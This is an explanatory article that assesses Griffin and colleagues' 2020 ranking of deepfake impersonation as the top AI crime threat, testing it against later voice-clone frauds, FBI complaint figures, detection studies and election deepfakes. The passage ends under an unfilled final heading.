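# Lewis Griffin's 2020 ranking of deepfakes as the top AI crime threat, and how it held up

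## How the 2020 study came to rank audio and video impersonation first

In August 2020, *AI-enabled future crime*, a paper by Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin in the journal *Crime Science*, ranked crimes that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible over the next 15 years. Audio/video impersonation, the use of faked sound or pictures to pass as a real person, came first. Lewis Griffin, the paper's senior author, was a professor of computer science at University College London (UCL), and Matthew Caldwell, its first author, worked in the same department. UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime funded the work. The centre aims to work out how changes in technology, society or the environment might make new crimes possible, as Greatrix explained in a blog post, *AI enabled future crime* (2020).

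A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The IET, a British engineering institution, describes the typical deepfake as a video in which AI has replaced one person with another, and The Independent, in *Deepfakes are the most dangerous crime of the future, researchers say*, applied the word only to video. The study also covered audio, including voice cloning, which uses recordings of a particular person to generate speech that sounds like them. Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training* (2023) uses a broader term, "speech deepfake", for any synthetic voice that a machine-learning model produces, whether or not it imitates a real person.

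### The workshop

Griffin designed the analysis and wrote the paper with Caldwell, but the ratings came from 31 delegates whom the team invited to a two-day residential workshop in February 2019. Fourteen were academics from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield, in fields from computer science to public policy. Seven came from private companies and trade bodies, including the British Retail Consortium and the identity-checking firm iProov. The other ten worked for public bodies such as the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Almost all the delegates were based in Britain, but three from the private sector came from Poland.

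The organisers had collected examples of AI and crime from research papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, treating the last two as a gauge of what people were worried about. They sorted the examples into four themes and gave each a session: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and ways of beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software. Each session opened with a briefing on the technology and on crimes the organisers had already thought of. Delegates then split into groups of four to six, mixed by background, and rated those crimes along with any they had added. The organisers therefore had some influence over which crimes were rated, but delegates did not have to share their views of them. Delegates could also count an act as a crime even if no law yet forbade it, because the organisers assumed that laws would adapt.

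Each group rated every crime on four dimensions:

- *Harm* meant damage to victims or to society, with terror included. Delegates had to assume that the crime succeeded, so that a far-fetched crime did not lose marks here for being far-fetched.
- *Criminal profit* meant how far the crime achieved the criminal's aim, whether that was money, terror or the ruin of a reputation.
- *Achievability* meant how feasible the crime was, given the technology, data and skill it needed.
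- *Defeatability* meant how hard the crime was to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name misleads, because a high score went to crimes that are hard to stop.

The groups rated the crimes by q-sorting, a technique that the psychologist William Stephenson set out in the 1950s. Each group had one large grid for each dimension, with 16 places in seven columns that held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on the grid, with the mildest to the left and the worst to the right, and they could move the notes as new crimes came up. On the harm grid, only one crime could go in the far right column and only two in the column beside it, so a group could not rate everything as alarming. Groups also did not have to settle small differences between middling crimes, because the middle columns held three or four notes each.

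### From sticky notes to a score

After the workshop, the authors gave the columns scores from -3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes that were nearly the same ("drone swarms" with "autonomous attack drones", for example) and averaged the results across the six groups. Then they rescaled each dimension to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

A harm rating of 1.0 therefore means one standard deviation more harmful than the average crime on the list. A crime rated 0 is average for the list and may still be harmful. Every number in the study is relative in this way, so one crime would have come first even if all of them had been trivial. The scores don't predict how many deepfake frauds there would be or what they would cost.

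To get from four ratings to one ranking, Caldwell and colleagues computed a severity score:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for how likely criminals would be to carry out the crime successfully, and the second for how bad it would be if they did. The crime's score is the smaller of the two.

| Invented crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Severity |
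|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime B is more frightening than crime A, and its four ratings add up to 4.0 against crime A's 3.5. It still scores 0, because the score is the smaller of a crime's two sums, and crime B's smaller sum is 0. It is somewhat harder to stop than the average crime on the list, but it is harder to commit by the same amount, so those two ratings cancel out. Taking the minimum rewards crimes that are both plausible and damaging. More harm would not raise crime B's score, because a high sum cannot make up for a low one.

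Because the ratings were summed, a high rating on one criterion could still offset a low one on another. Delegates thought attacks using driverless vehicles as weapons would be fairly easy to stop with the barriers and traffic restrictions that cities already use against human drivers, but they also rated the attacks as highly achievable, and the crime finished near the top. The researchers then grouped the scores into eight levels, since scores based on sticky notes were not accurate enough to support finer distinctions.

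### Why impersonation came first

Audio/video impersonation rated highly on all four dimensions, which is the profile that the formula favours. These consistently high ratings also make its first place less sensitive to changes in the weights than the places below it. Changing the weights can move a crime a long way up or down the ranking if it is strong on two dimensions and weak on the other two.

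The authors reasoned that people tend to believe what they see and hear, and that courts have often given recordings legal force, despite a long history of trick photography. They saw a threat to that trust in a recent development, the generative adversarial network, which is a pair of machine-learning systems trained against each other. One produces fakes, and the other looks for flaws in them, which helps the first improve. By 2019 such methods could already convincingly imitate someone following a fixed script, and the authors expected imitations that could hold a conversation to come next. They also noted that the crime did not require a large investment.

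Delegates imagined that a fraudster might appear on a video call to elderly parents as their own child and ask for money, that someone might imitate a voice over the phone to get into a secure system, and that a fake video might show a public figure saying or doing something disgraceful, to change public support for them. Greatrix mentions that criminals in Mexico had carried out the first of these frauds without AI, using actors to play the relatives on video calls. This supports the delegates' reasoning better than any demonstration of the technology could have, because it shows that the fraud worked even with a poor likeness and was limited by the supply of actors.

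Those examples do not include pornography, the most common use of deepfakes at the time. The Independent reported in its article on the study that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornographic and that nearly all of these showed women. The authors presented their examples as a selection, and they counted reputational damage among the harms.

Impersonation looked hard to stop for two reasons. Researchers had had some success detecting fakes with software, but the authors doubted that this would keep working in the long run. The Independent wrote that a detector has to succeed every time, while a forger has to succeed only once. Even a good detector can only catch fakes that pass through it, and fakes can spread by many routes that nobody controls. The only effective defence might therefore be for people to change their behaviour. The authors thought the most likely change was a general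 distrust of recordings, including genuine ones, which they considered a harm in itself.

Impersonation rated high on all four dimensions, but lowest on profit. The authors expected thefts by impersonation to work best against individuals, who have less to steal than institutions do. They also thought impersonation aimed at society as a whole might have a large effect or none, so a criminal could not count on it. The first reason is the part of the entry most open to challenge, because it assumes that companies are harder to fool than individuals such as parents.

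Besides impersonation, the group of high concern included five crimes: driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each recipient, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and fake news written by AI.

In a separate chart, Caldwell and colleagues plotted how difficult each crime would be to defeat against its harm or profit. They suggested that the best targets for intervention would be crimes that do great harm but are relatively easy to defeat. Impersonation is harmful but hard to defeat, so its high rank was not a recommendation to spend money there first. A government following the study might reasonably have started with a crime lower on the list.

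### The authors' own doubts

The authors were unsure how to weight the four dimensions against each other and described their approach as "only broadly indicative". They also found the dimensions imprecise. The "profit" of a terrorist attack is hard to compare with that of an embezzlement, yet delegates had to put both on the same grid. The crimes were also awkward to compare because some were specific offences and others were whole families of offences.

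Six groups produced too little data to analyse disagreement in detail, so the only measure of it in the paper is the spread of the middle half of the groups' ratings. The reasons given for each ranking are less well supported than the ranking itself, because nobody kept a systematic record of the discussions. Where the paper describes what delegates thought, it relies on the impressions of the organisers, who were in the room and had written the briefings. The explanation for why impersonation came first is therefore partly their reconstruction.

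The news also influenced the workshop. Griffin and his co-authors accepted that anxiety about election interference and disinformation had shaped the discussions, and that some of these worries might prove short-lived or parochial. During the workshop, The Guardian reported on a new text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the paper cites that story in support of the high achievability rating for AI-authored fake news.

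Eighteen months passed between the workshop and publication, a long time in this field. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 210*, Clark (2020) noted that delegates had rated some crimes that depend on generated text as fairly hard to commit, and asked how far newer text generators such as GPT-3 had changed that. The objection has some force, but it does not apply to all such crimes, since delegates had rated tailored phishing high for achievability and fake news above average. It has even less bearing on the first-place ranking, because impersonation depends on audio and video and was already rated highly achievable.

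The sources disagree about whether the study covered 18 crimes or 20, but impersonation ranks first either way. The paper's abstract and its account of the ratings give 18, though the descriptions that follow cover 20: six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low. Journalists repeated both numbers. Wells's *2035's biggest A.I. threat is already here* and Vice's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* give 18. The full title of ZDNet's *Evil AI* gives 20, but the list at the end has 19 entries because it omits the exploitation of biased algorithms.

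### What Griffin said, and what the headlines made of it

UCL announced the results on 4 August 2020 in a press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat*. Griffin's only statement in it was general and did not mention deepfakes. He said that the potential for criminal use of AI had grown along with its capabilities, and that to prepare for the threats "we need to identify what these threats might be". Caldwell was more specific, arguing that people's online activity can make or break their reputations, and that digital crimes differ from most traditional ones because criminals can share, repeat and sell the techniques. A criminal without technical skill could then buy the difficult part, an arrangement known as crime as a service.

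No further interview with Griffin about the ranking has come to light from 2020. The Independent and ZDNet quoted Caldwell. Wells and the technology news site Verdict quoted Shane Johnson, the director of the Dawes Centre, who wanted policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" arrived. European Scientist carried a 2023 comment by Griffin about a different study, on whether people can recognise synthetic speech. He advised governments and organisations to plan for the abuse of generative AI (software that produces text, sound or images) and to recognise its benefits. The delegates concluded in 2020 that deepfakes were the gravest AI crime, and it is a mistake to report their conclusion as Griffin's personal warning.

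UCL's headline is defensible because the delegates' ratings did put deepfakes first, but it is firmer than the paper. The paper calls impersonation the "most-concerning type of crime out of all those considered", which limits the claim to the crimes on the list and to the concern of the people who rated them. It also calls the results speculative and a "snapshot of prevailing concerns". UCL described the participants as 31 people with expertise in AI, which is generous for a group that included police and retail representatives. The researchers had used a looser criterion, inviting people for their interest and expertise in AI and future crime.

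Some retellings made broader claims than the study did. The Independent called deepfakes the most dangerous crime of the future in its headline, without limiting the claim to AI crime. The IET later wrote that the study had ranked them the most harmful application of AI, although harm was only one of four ratings and the study ranked only crimes. Greatrix, writing from within UCL, was more careful and said that participants had *perceived* impersonation to be the biggest threat.

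In the summer of 2020 the top ranking was still mostly a prediction, and the coverage cited no actual deepfake crimes. Verdict remarked that deepfakes had so far been more an abstract concern than a feature of real cases. ZDNet illustrated the danger with a doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which The Independent pointed out was not a deepfake. Its other example was a campaign group's harmless demonstration, in which Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn appeared to endorse each other for prime minister.

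The delegates considered threats up to 15 years ahead, a period that ends in early 2034 if counted from the workshop and in August 2035 if counted from publication. Late 2026 is about halfway through, so any verdict now is interim. The delegates didn't predict when particular crimes would appear, so one that has hardly appeared by 2026 could still turn out to deserve its ranking.

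## Fraud with cloned voices and faked video

Fraud is the easiest part of the forecast to test, because victims can usually say how much they lost. The first known case was in 2019, before the paper, when the chief executive of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary on the orders of a voice he took for his manager's. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before, asking him to authorise transfers of $35 million. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), which Griffin co-wrote, reports that the manager sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. He may have sent far more, because the Forbes article it cites for the case had "$35 Million Bank Heist" in its headline.

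### A recorded meeting at Arup

Arup, a London engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to a deepfake scam in January 2024. Hong Kong police described the crime in February without naming the firm, and Arup identified itself as the victim in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

The fraud began in mid-January, when a finance employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*, the sender asked the employee to join an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people.

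On the video call, the employee saw colleagues from head office whom he recognised. Kong reported in *Everyone looked real* that everyone else on the call was a digital copy of a real person. The employee briefly introduced himself and had no other chance to speak. The "chief financial officer" gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. In *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a lawmaker in June 2024, the security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had made the whole meeting in advance from video clips and voice recordings they found online. After the call, the fraudsters kept sending payment instructions by instant message.

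Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The false executive also deceived other staff in Hong Kong through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted headquarters in Britain, about a week after the transfers. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

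The technology in this case was less advanced than the headlines implied. The thieves needed only fakes that followed a script, not the conversational kind that Griffin and his colleagues had predicted in 2020 would come next. They arranged the meeting so that nobody would expect a conversation. The speaker was senior and busy, the deal was secret, and the employee was there to listen. Seeing several familiar faces in the meeting probably did as much to convince him as how closely any one of them resembled the real person.

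In a World Economic Forum interview about the case, *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". The thieves had not broken into any of Arup's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes. He admitted it wasn't very convincing, but the attempt supports the delegates' view that the crime needs little skill or money.

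A similar fraud followed within months. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong sent almost HK$4 million after a video call of nearly 30 minutes with a fake chief financial officer. Police believed the fraudster had again played altered public footage during the call.

### Companies as victims

The corporate cases are evidence against Griffin and his co-authors' expectation that theft by impersonation would work best against individuals, who have less to steal. A fraudster has to fool only one employee who can move the company's money. That employee may be easier to fool with a fake executive than a parent is with a fake child, because staff are used to taking orders from executives they seldom meet.

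The sums have since grown. In September 2026, Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* described a fraud against Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group. The delegates' example involved elderly parents, but this fraud deceived the bank's chairman, who believed a request was genuine and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers abroad. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* puts the amount at €95 million.

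In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). According to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026), a false managing director allegedly rang someone in accounts about a confidential deal, and a false solicitor rang soon afterwards with the bank details. The second call made the first more believable and gave the employee less reason to check with anyone else. The reported victims include a British technology company that lost about $11.5 million and a Missouri hospital system that lost nearly $5 million. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations.

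It is harder to say how common such attacks are. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. The three-quarters figure may be too high, because a bad phone line can also make a voice sound artificial, and security chiefs have some interest in a threat that justifies their budgets.

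Police figures from Hong Kong are much lower, with three reports of deepfake fraud between January and November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*. Police recorded 9,204 telephone scams that year, according to the government's *LCQ9* from October 2025. But the three deepfake cases involved more than HK$560 million in total.

### Relatives and investors

Griffin and his co-authors had in mind individuals like the parents in the delegates' first example. In a distress scam, also called a grandparent scam, the caller poses as a relative in an emergency. To clone the relative's voice, the fraudster needs a recording, which a video on social media can supply. A few samples are enough for a realistic clone, according to Mai and her co-authors. The victim then hears a grandchild in tears after an accident or an arrest. A second caller, posing as a lawyer or a police officer, may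 take over to name a sum and insist on secrecy. The clone only has to fool a frightened listener for a few seconds over the phone. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, fraudsters now also imitate close friends and use other kinds of emergency.

Officials recorded very little about cloned voices in these scams from 2021 to 2024. The FBI warned the public about generative AI and financial fraud in December 2024, but it had no category for AI in its complaint figures for 2023 or 2024. Hong Kong police began to keep separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023, and none of the cases they described up to November 2024 was a call from a relative in distress. Telephone scams of all kinds nearly tripled there, from 3,213 in 2023 to 9,204 in 2024, so fraudsters evidently did well without cloned voices, or at least without any that police could identify. Some clones may have gone undetected,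 because victims seldom have a recording of the call and a good clone sounds like the relative it imitates.

In investment fraud, fraudsters can use deepfakes to build a victim's trust over weeks. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people in a ring that had taken HK$360 million from men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. Members of the ring swapped their faces for those of attractive women on video calls, courted the victims and steered them to fake cryptocurrency trading platforms, according to The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024). The live calls addressed an obvious doubt about an online romance, whether the other person looks like the photographs.

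This case only partly fits the crime the delegates ranked first, in which a fraudster impersonates a particular person the victim trusts. These victims had never met the women whose faces they saw. Fake endorsements by celebrities and company heads, which the FBI also reports in investment scams, are a closer match, but there is less evidence that they work on their own. Hong Kong police found 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and November 2024 and had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

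### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published its first count of AI-related complaints for 2025. It recorded 22,364, about 2 per cent of all 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.877 billion total. The table shows the most relevant crime types, with averages and shares calculated from the FBI's totals. "Business email compromise" is the FBI's name for payment fraud against companies and people who regularly make wire transfers, and it covers phone calls and virtual meetings as well as email.

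| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 | 7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 | 1% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 | 2% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 | 4% |

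Investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, the crime closest to the delegates' first example, cost victims just over $5 million, and the FBI does not make clear whether all of that involved AI. The breakdown is incomplete because the crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

Businesses lost more per complaint, but they filed few complaints, and individuals lost most of the money. Griffin and his colleagues were roughly right about who would lose the most in total, but wrong to think that individuals have little to steal. People aged 60 or over reported $352 million in AI-related losses, often from savings built up over a lifetime.

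SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims may not notice that a fraudster used AI. The FBI similarly takes the total cost of investment scams, more than $8 billion, as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The point about unnoticed AI is sound, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion is poor evidence for it. Investment fraud was a large business before these tools existed, and some of the money surely went to fraudsters who did not use them.

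In any case, the count is not a minimum for deepfakes, because IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI. This includes chatbots that write love letters or keep up thousands of conversations with possible investors. Read literally, the definition would also include a fake trading platform that advertised an AI trading robot but used no AI. The FBI's figures therefore can't show whether losses from deepfakes are well below $893 million or, if most victims never notice the fakes, well above it.

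### Telling real speech from fake

The delegates also rated impersonation as difficult to defeat. Griffin later helped to test part of that claim in the speech study that prompted his 2023 comment on generative AI. He and his colleagues Kimberly Mai, Sergi Bray and Toby Davies asked 529 people to tell real speech from computer-generated speech. Of these, 281 heard a woman reading from non-fiction books in English, and 248 heard a different woman speaking Mandarin. A speech generator trained on each woman's recordings produced the fakes.

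Some participants judged 20 clips one at a time, about half of them fake. They recognised 73 per cent of the fakes and 68 per cent of the genuine clips. English and Mandarin speakers did about equally well. The rest heard the same sentence twice, once spoken by the woman and once generated by computer, and picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time, but few people who answer a suspicious call have a genuine recording of the same words to compare it with.

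Training helped little. Half the participants first listened to five clips labelled as fake, which raised their confidence-weighted scores by about four percentage points. Replaying the clips or spending longer on the task made no useful difference. Participants gave the same reasons, such as pauses and intonation, for correct and incorrect judgments, so there was no reliable clue to teach.

The errors on genuine clips would make a score of 73 per cent nearly useless in daily life. If 10 of every 1,000 calls were fake and people judged them as the participants did, they would catch about 7 of the fakes but also reject about 319 of the 990 genuine calls.

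Mai and her colleagues used an older speech generator and told listeners to expect fakes, so people probably do worse against current clones that arrive without warning. But the voices in the experiment belonged to strangers, and a mother might notice something wrong in a clone of her son, though the energy executive in 2019 thought he knew the voice and was still fooled. The clips were also recordings of read sentences, without the context that might give a fraudster away, such as a wrong name or an odd request.

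Software did better or worse than the listeners depending on its training. Detectors trained on the same two women's voices separated real from fake perfectly. Detectors trained on other recordings often mistook genuine speech for fake and scored 25 per cent on a scale where guessing would score 50. A bank screening calls would face the same problem as the second group, because it cannot train a detector on every voice and every speech generator. The researchers found that averaging many listeners' answers was more dependable, scoring about 95 per cent on the same scale. That could help fact-checkers assess a public recording, but it cannot help one person on the phone.

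*Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (World Economic Forum, 2025) puts people's success at spotting deepfakes at only 55 to 60 per cent. That is lower than the 73 per cent for speech, but the comparison is rough because the newer figure covers deepfakes in general. According to ThePrint, the accuracy of leading automatic detectors drops by 45 to 50 per cent when they move from laboratory tests to deepfakes in circulation. Mai and her colleagues had found the same weakness on a small scale, and it supports the doubt Griffin and his colleagues expressed in 2020 that detection software would keep working.

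The delegates' rating covered prevention as well as detection, but the evidence for the prevention part is weaker. The Arup employee exposed the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so a week or two earlier would have stopped it. Heaton argues that the frauds in the American case worked because the companies' procedures allowed a convincing voice to authorise a payment. A company can change that cheaply by requiring staff to ring back on a number they already have before they send money. Hong Kong police give families similar advice, but it is harder for a grandparent to follow when the voice on the line is crying and there is no finance department to enforce the rule.

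## Deepfakes in politics and the distrust of genuine recordings

The delegates at the 2019 workshop also expected people to fake recordings of public figures to manipulate support for them. Caldwell, Griffin and their co-authors added that convincing fakes would make it easier to discredit genuine evidence. Both predictions are harder to test than the one about fraud, because voters who are deceived have no record of it comparable to a bank statement.

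### Zelensky's false surrender

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. His head sat on a pale, almost motionless body, and the voice did not sound like his. Hackers put a still from the video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a matching message in its news ticker. The video also circulated on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian social network VKontakte. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported in its *Russian War Report* (2022) that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy created only two hours earlier.

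The fake did not last long. Ukraine's government had warned on 2 March that such a video might come, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database, and Zelensky posted a denial minutes after the station reported the hack. Meta then removed the video from its platforms.

No evidence has emerged that any soldier surrendered because of the Zelensky deepfake. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, wrote that it "didn’t fool anyone", but they could not have known that. DFRLab found commenters in Russia who thought Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, the media scholar David Nemer pointed out that people abroad could check the video easily because they had steady internet connections and several sources of news, which Ukrainians and Russians lacked.

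The fake was poor, the public was expecting it, and the victim could answer at once from his own phone. The hack is more worrying, because the attackers had taken over a news outlet that viewers had reason to trust, and people usually judge a video by where it comes from, as Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) observed in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*. Hetzner and Kahn thought that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake, but that soon stopped being true, at least for voices.

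### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording began to spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority.

Both quickly said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI. But the recording came out during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage, so the denials were less likely to reach people who had heard it. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered faked video but did not clearly cover faked audio.

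Progressive Slovakia lost, with about 18 per cent of the vote against 23 per cent for Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who became prime minister. Some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election, which is possible but unproven. Smer had led most polls for months, and no survey compared voters who had heard the recording with similar voters who had not. Five points is also a lot to attribute to one clip, although a late smear could have kept some of Šimečka's supporters at home.

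This case is still the closest match to what the delegates imagined. The forgers chose audio, which has fewer flaws to notice than video, and released it when the victims were least able to reply.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged Democrats to save their votes for the general election in November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

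Recipients complained at once, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Within weeks, reporters and investigators traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's challengers. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

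Biden won the primary easily, although his supporters had to write in his name. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the call. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan remarked in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that its effect depended on voters believing the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. The acquittal therefore sets little precedent for using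 a cloned voice in an ordinary election. The fine did not depend on the use of AI, since American robocall rules already covered deceptive caller IDs.

### What the counts of 2024 found

Three famous cases cannot show how common political deepfakes are. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 were apparently meant to improve the campaign's own material. One Californian candidate who lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals.

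For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the two researchers estimated that making similar content without AI, for example with a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Forgers often did without AI. An editor made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi, by cutting the word "not" from a video. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 American election.

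The cost estimate is strong evidence that AI added little to most of these deceptions. It is weaker evidence in a case like the Slovak one, where forgers without AI would have needed two good impersonators willing to commit a serious smear and keep quiet about it. A voice clone also takes minutes to make, which matters in the last two days of a campaign. The finding does not refute the delegates, because they did not claim that deepfakes were the only method that would work.

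Two other counts cover only the American election. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) examined 70 examples from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University maintain. They classified each deepfake by whether it looked realistic and whether it flattered or attacked its subject. Only 11.6 per cent, or about eight deepfakes, were both realistic and negative, the type most people have in mind when they worry about elections. Another 10.1 per cent were realistic and flattering. The remaining 78.3 per cent were plainly unreal, such as pictures of a candidate as a superhero or a film villain. These can still influence people, as advertising and cartoons do, but they aren't impersonation as the 2020 study used the term.

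*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) assembled a larger set of 231 deepfakes posted on social media between May and December 2024. Of these, 169 were images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips. Donald Trump appeared in 111 of the items and Kamala Harris in 79. Some of the material came from the Purdue database, so the two counts are not independent.

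Almost two thirds of the 231 deepfakes date from six days between 14 and 20 August. Postiglione and colleagues linked this surge to the Democratic convention and suggested that deepfakes tend to come three or four days before major events. The correlation was weak (0.21 at its highest, where 1 is a perfect match), and they gave the convention's opening date as 21 August when it was the 19th. A simpler explanation is that on 13 August Elon Musk's company xAI released an image generator with few restrictions to users of the social network X, and many of them spent the following days trying it out on politicians.

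The timing of the deepfakes poorly matches a last-minute campaign to deceive voters. The researchers found no surge before the presidential debates, and they recorded no deepfakes aimed at just one of the two parties in the week before election day. Engagement peaked at 79.9 million views on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew from the race, but view counts do not measure whether viewers believed what they saw.

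### What the counts may have missed

All these databases depend on someone noticing a fake and reporting it, so a convincing one shared in family WhatsApp groups could be missing from all of them. Postiglione and colleagues acknowledge that their data may omit deepfakes that circulated in private networks or that fact-checkers never flagged. They also had to drop 59 of the 414 items they first collected because these were no longer online, and platforms may have removed the most harmful ones first.

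The counts are better evidence against a large hidden effect on national elections than against small effects elsewhere. A fake that changed a national result would usually have to reach a great many people, some of whom would probably question it in public. A fake aimed at a few thousand voters in a close local race might not attract the same attention.

Simon and Altay (2025) argue more generally in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that large effects are doubtful because voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They also argue that most people who accept misinformation already agree with its message, so more or better fakes would mainly serve people who already have plenty of misinformation to choose from.

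Simon and Altay's argument is persuasive for the usual political smear. It is weakest for a fake that gives voters a false fact to act on, such as that a candidate has withdrawn or that a vote in January will cost them their vote in November. Such a fake does not have to change anyone's political opinions, so advertising experiments are of little use in judging the Biden robocall.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

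A fake of this type appeared in Ireland in October 2025, a few days before the presidential election. The video imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She denounced it, Meta took it down, and she won with 63 per cent of the vote. The deepfake evidently did not decide the result, but almost nothing could have overcome a lead that large.

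By then some campaigns were publishing deepfakes under their own names. Wack and colleagues report that in the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's team released realistic deepfakes attacking his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and others showing Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. Mamdani won. The White House shared images of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman. The delegates had been thinking of crimes, but much of this material is legal, which makes it harder to stop than they may have expected. It is also less deceptive when the public knows who made it.

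UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, describes a growing number of incidents across election cycles and warns that ordinary users can spread a single convincing fake faster than fact-checkers can respond. The Slovak recording shows that this worry is reasonable. But more incidents do not necessarily mean more influence. In the known cases from 2025, much as in 2024, the fakes were easy to make, opponents exposed them quickly, and nobody has shown that they changed a result.

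### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

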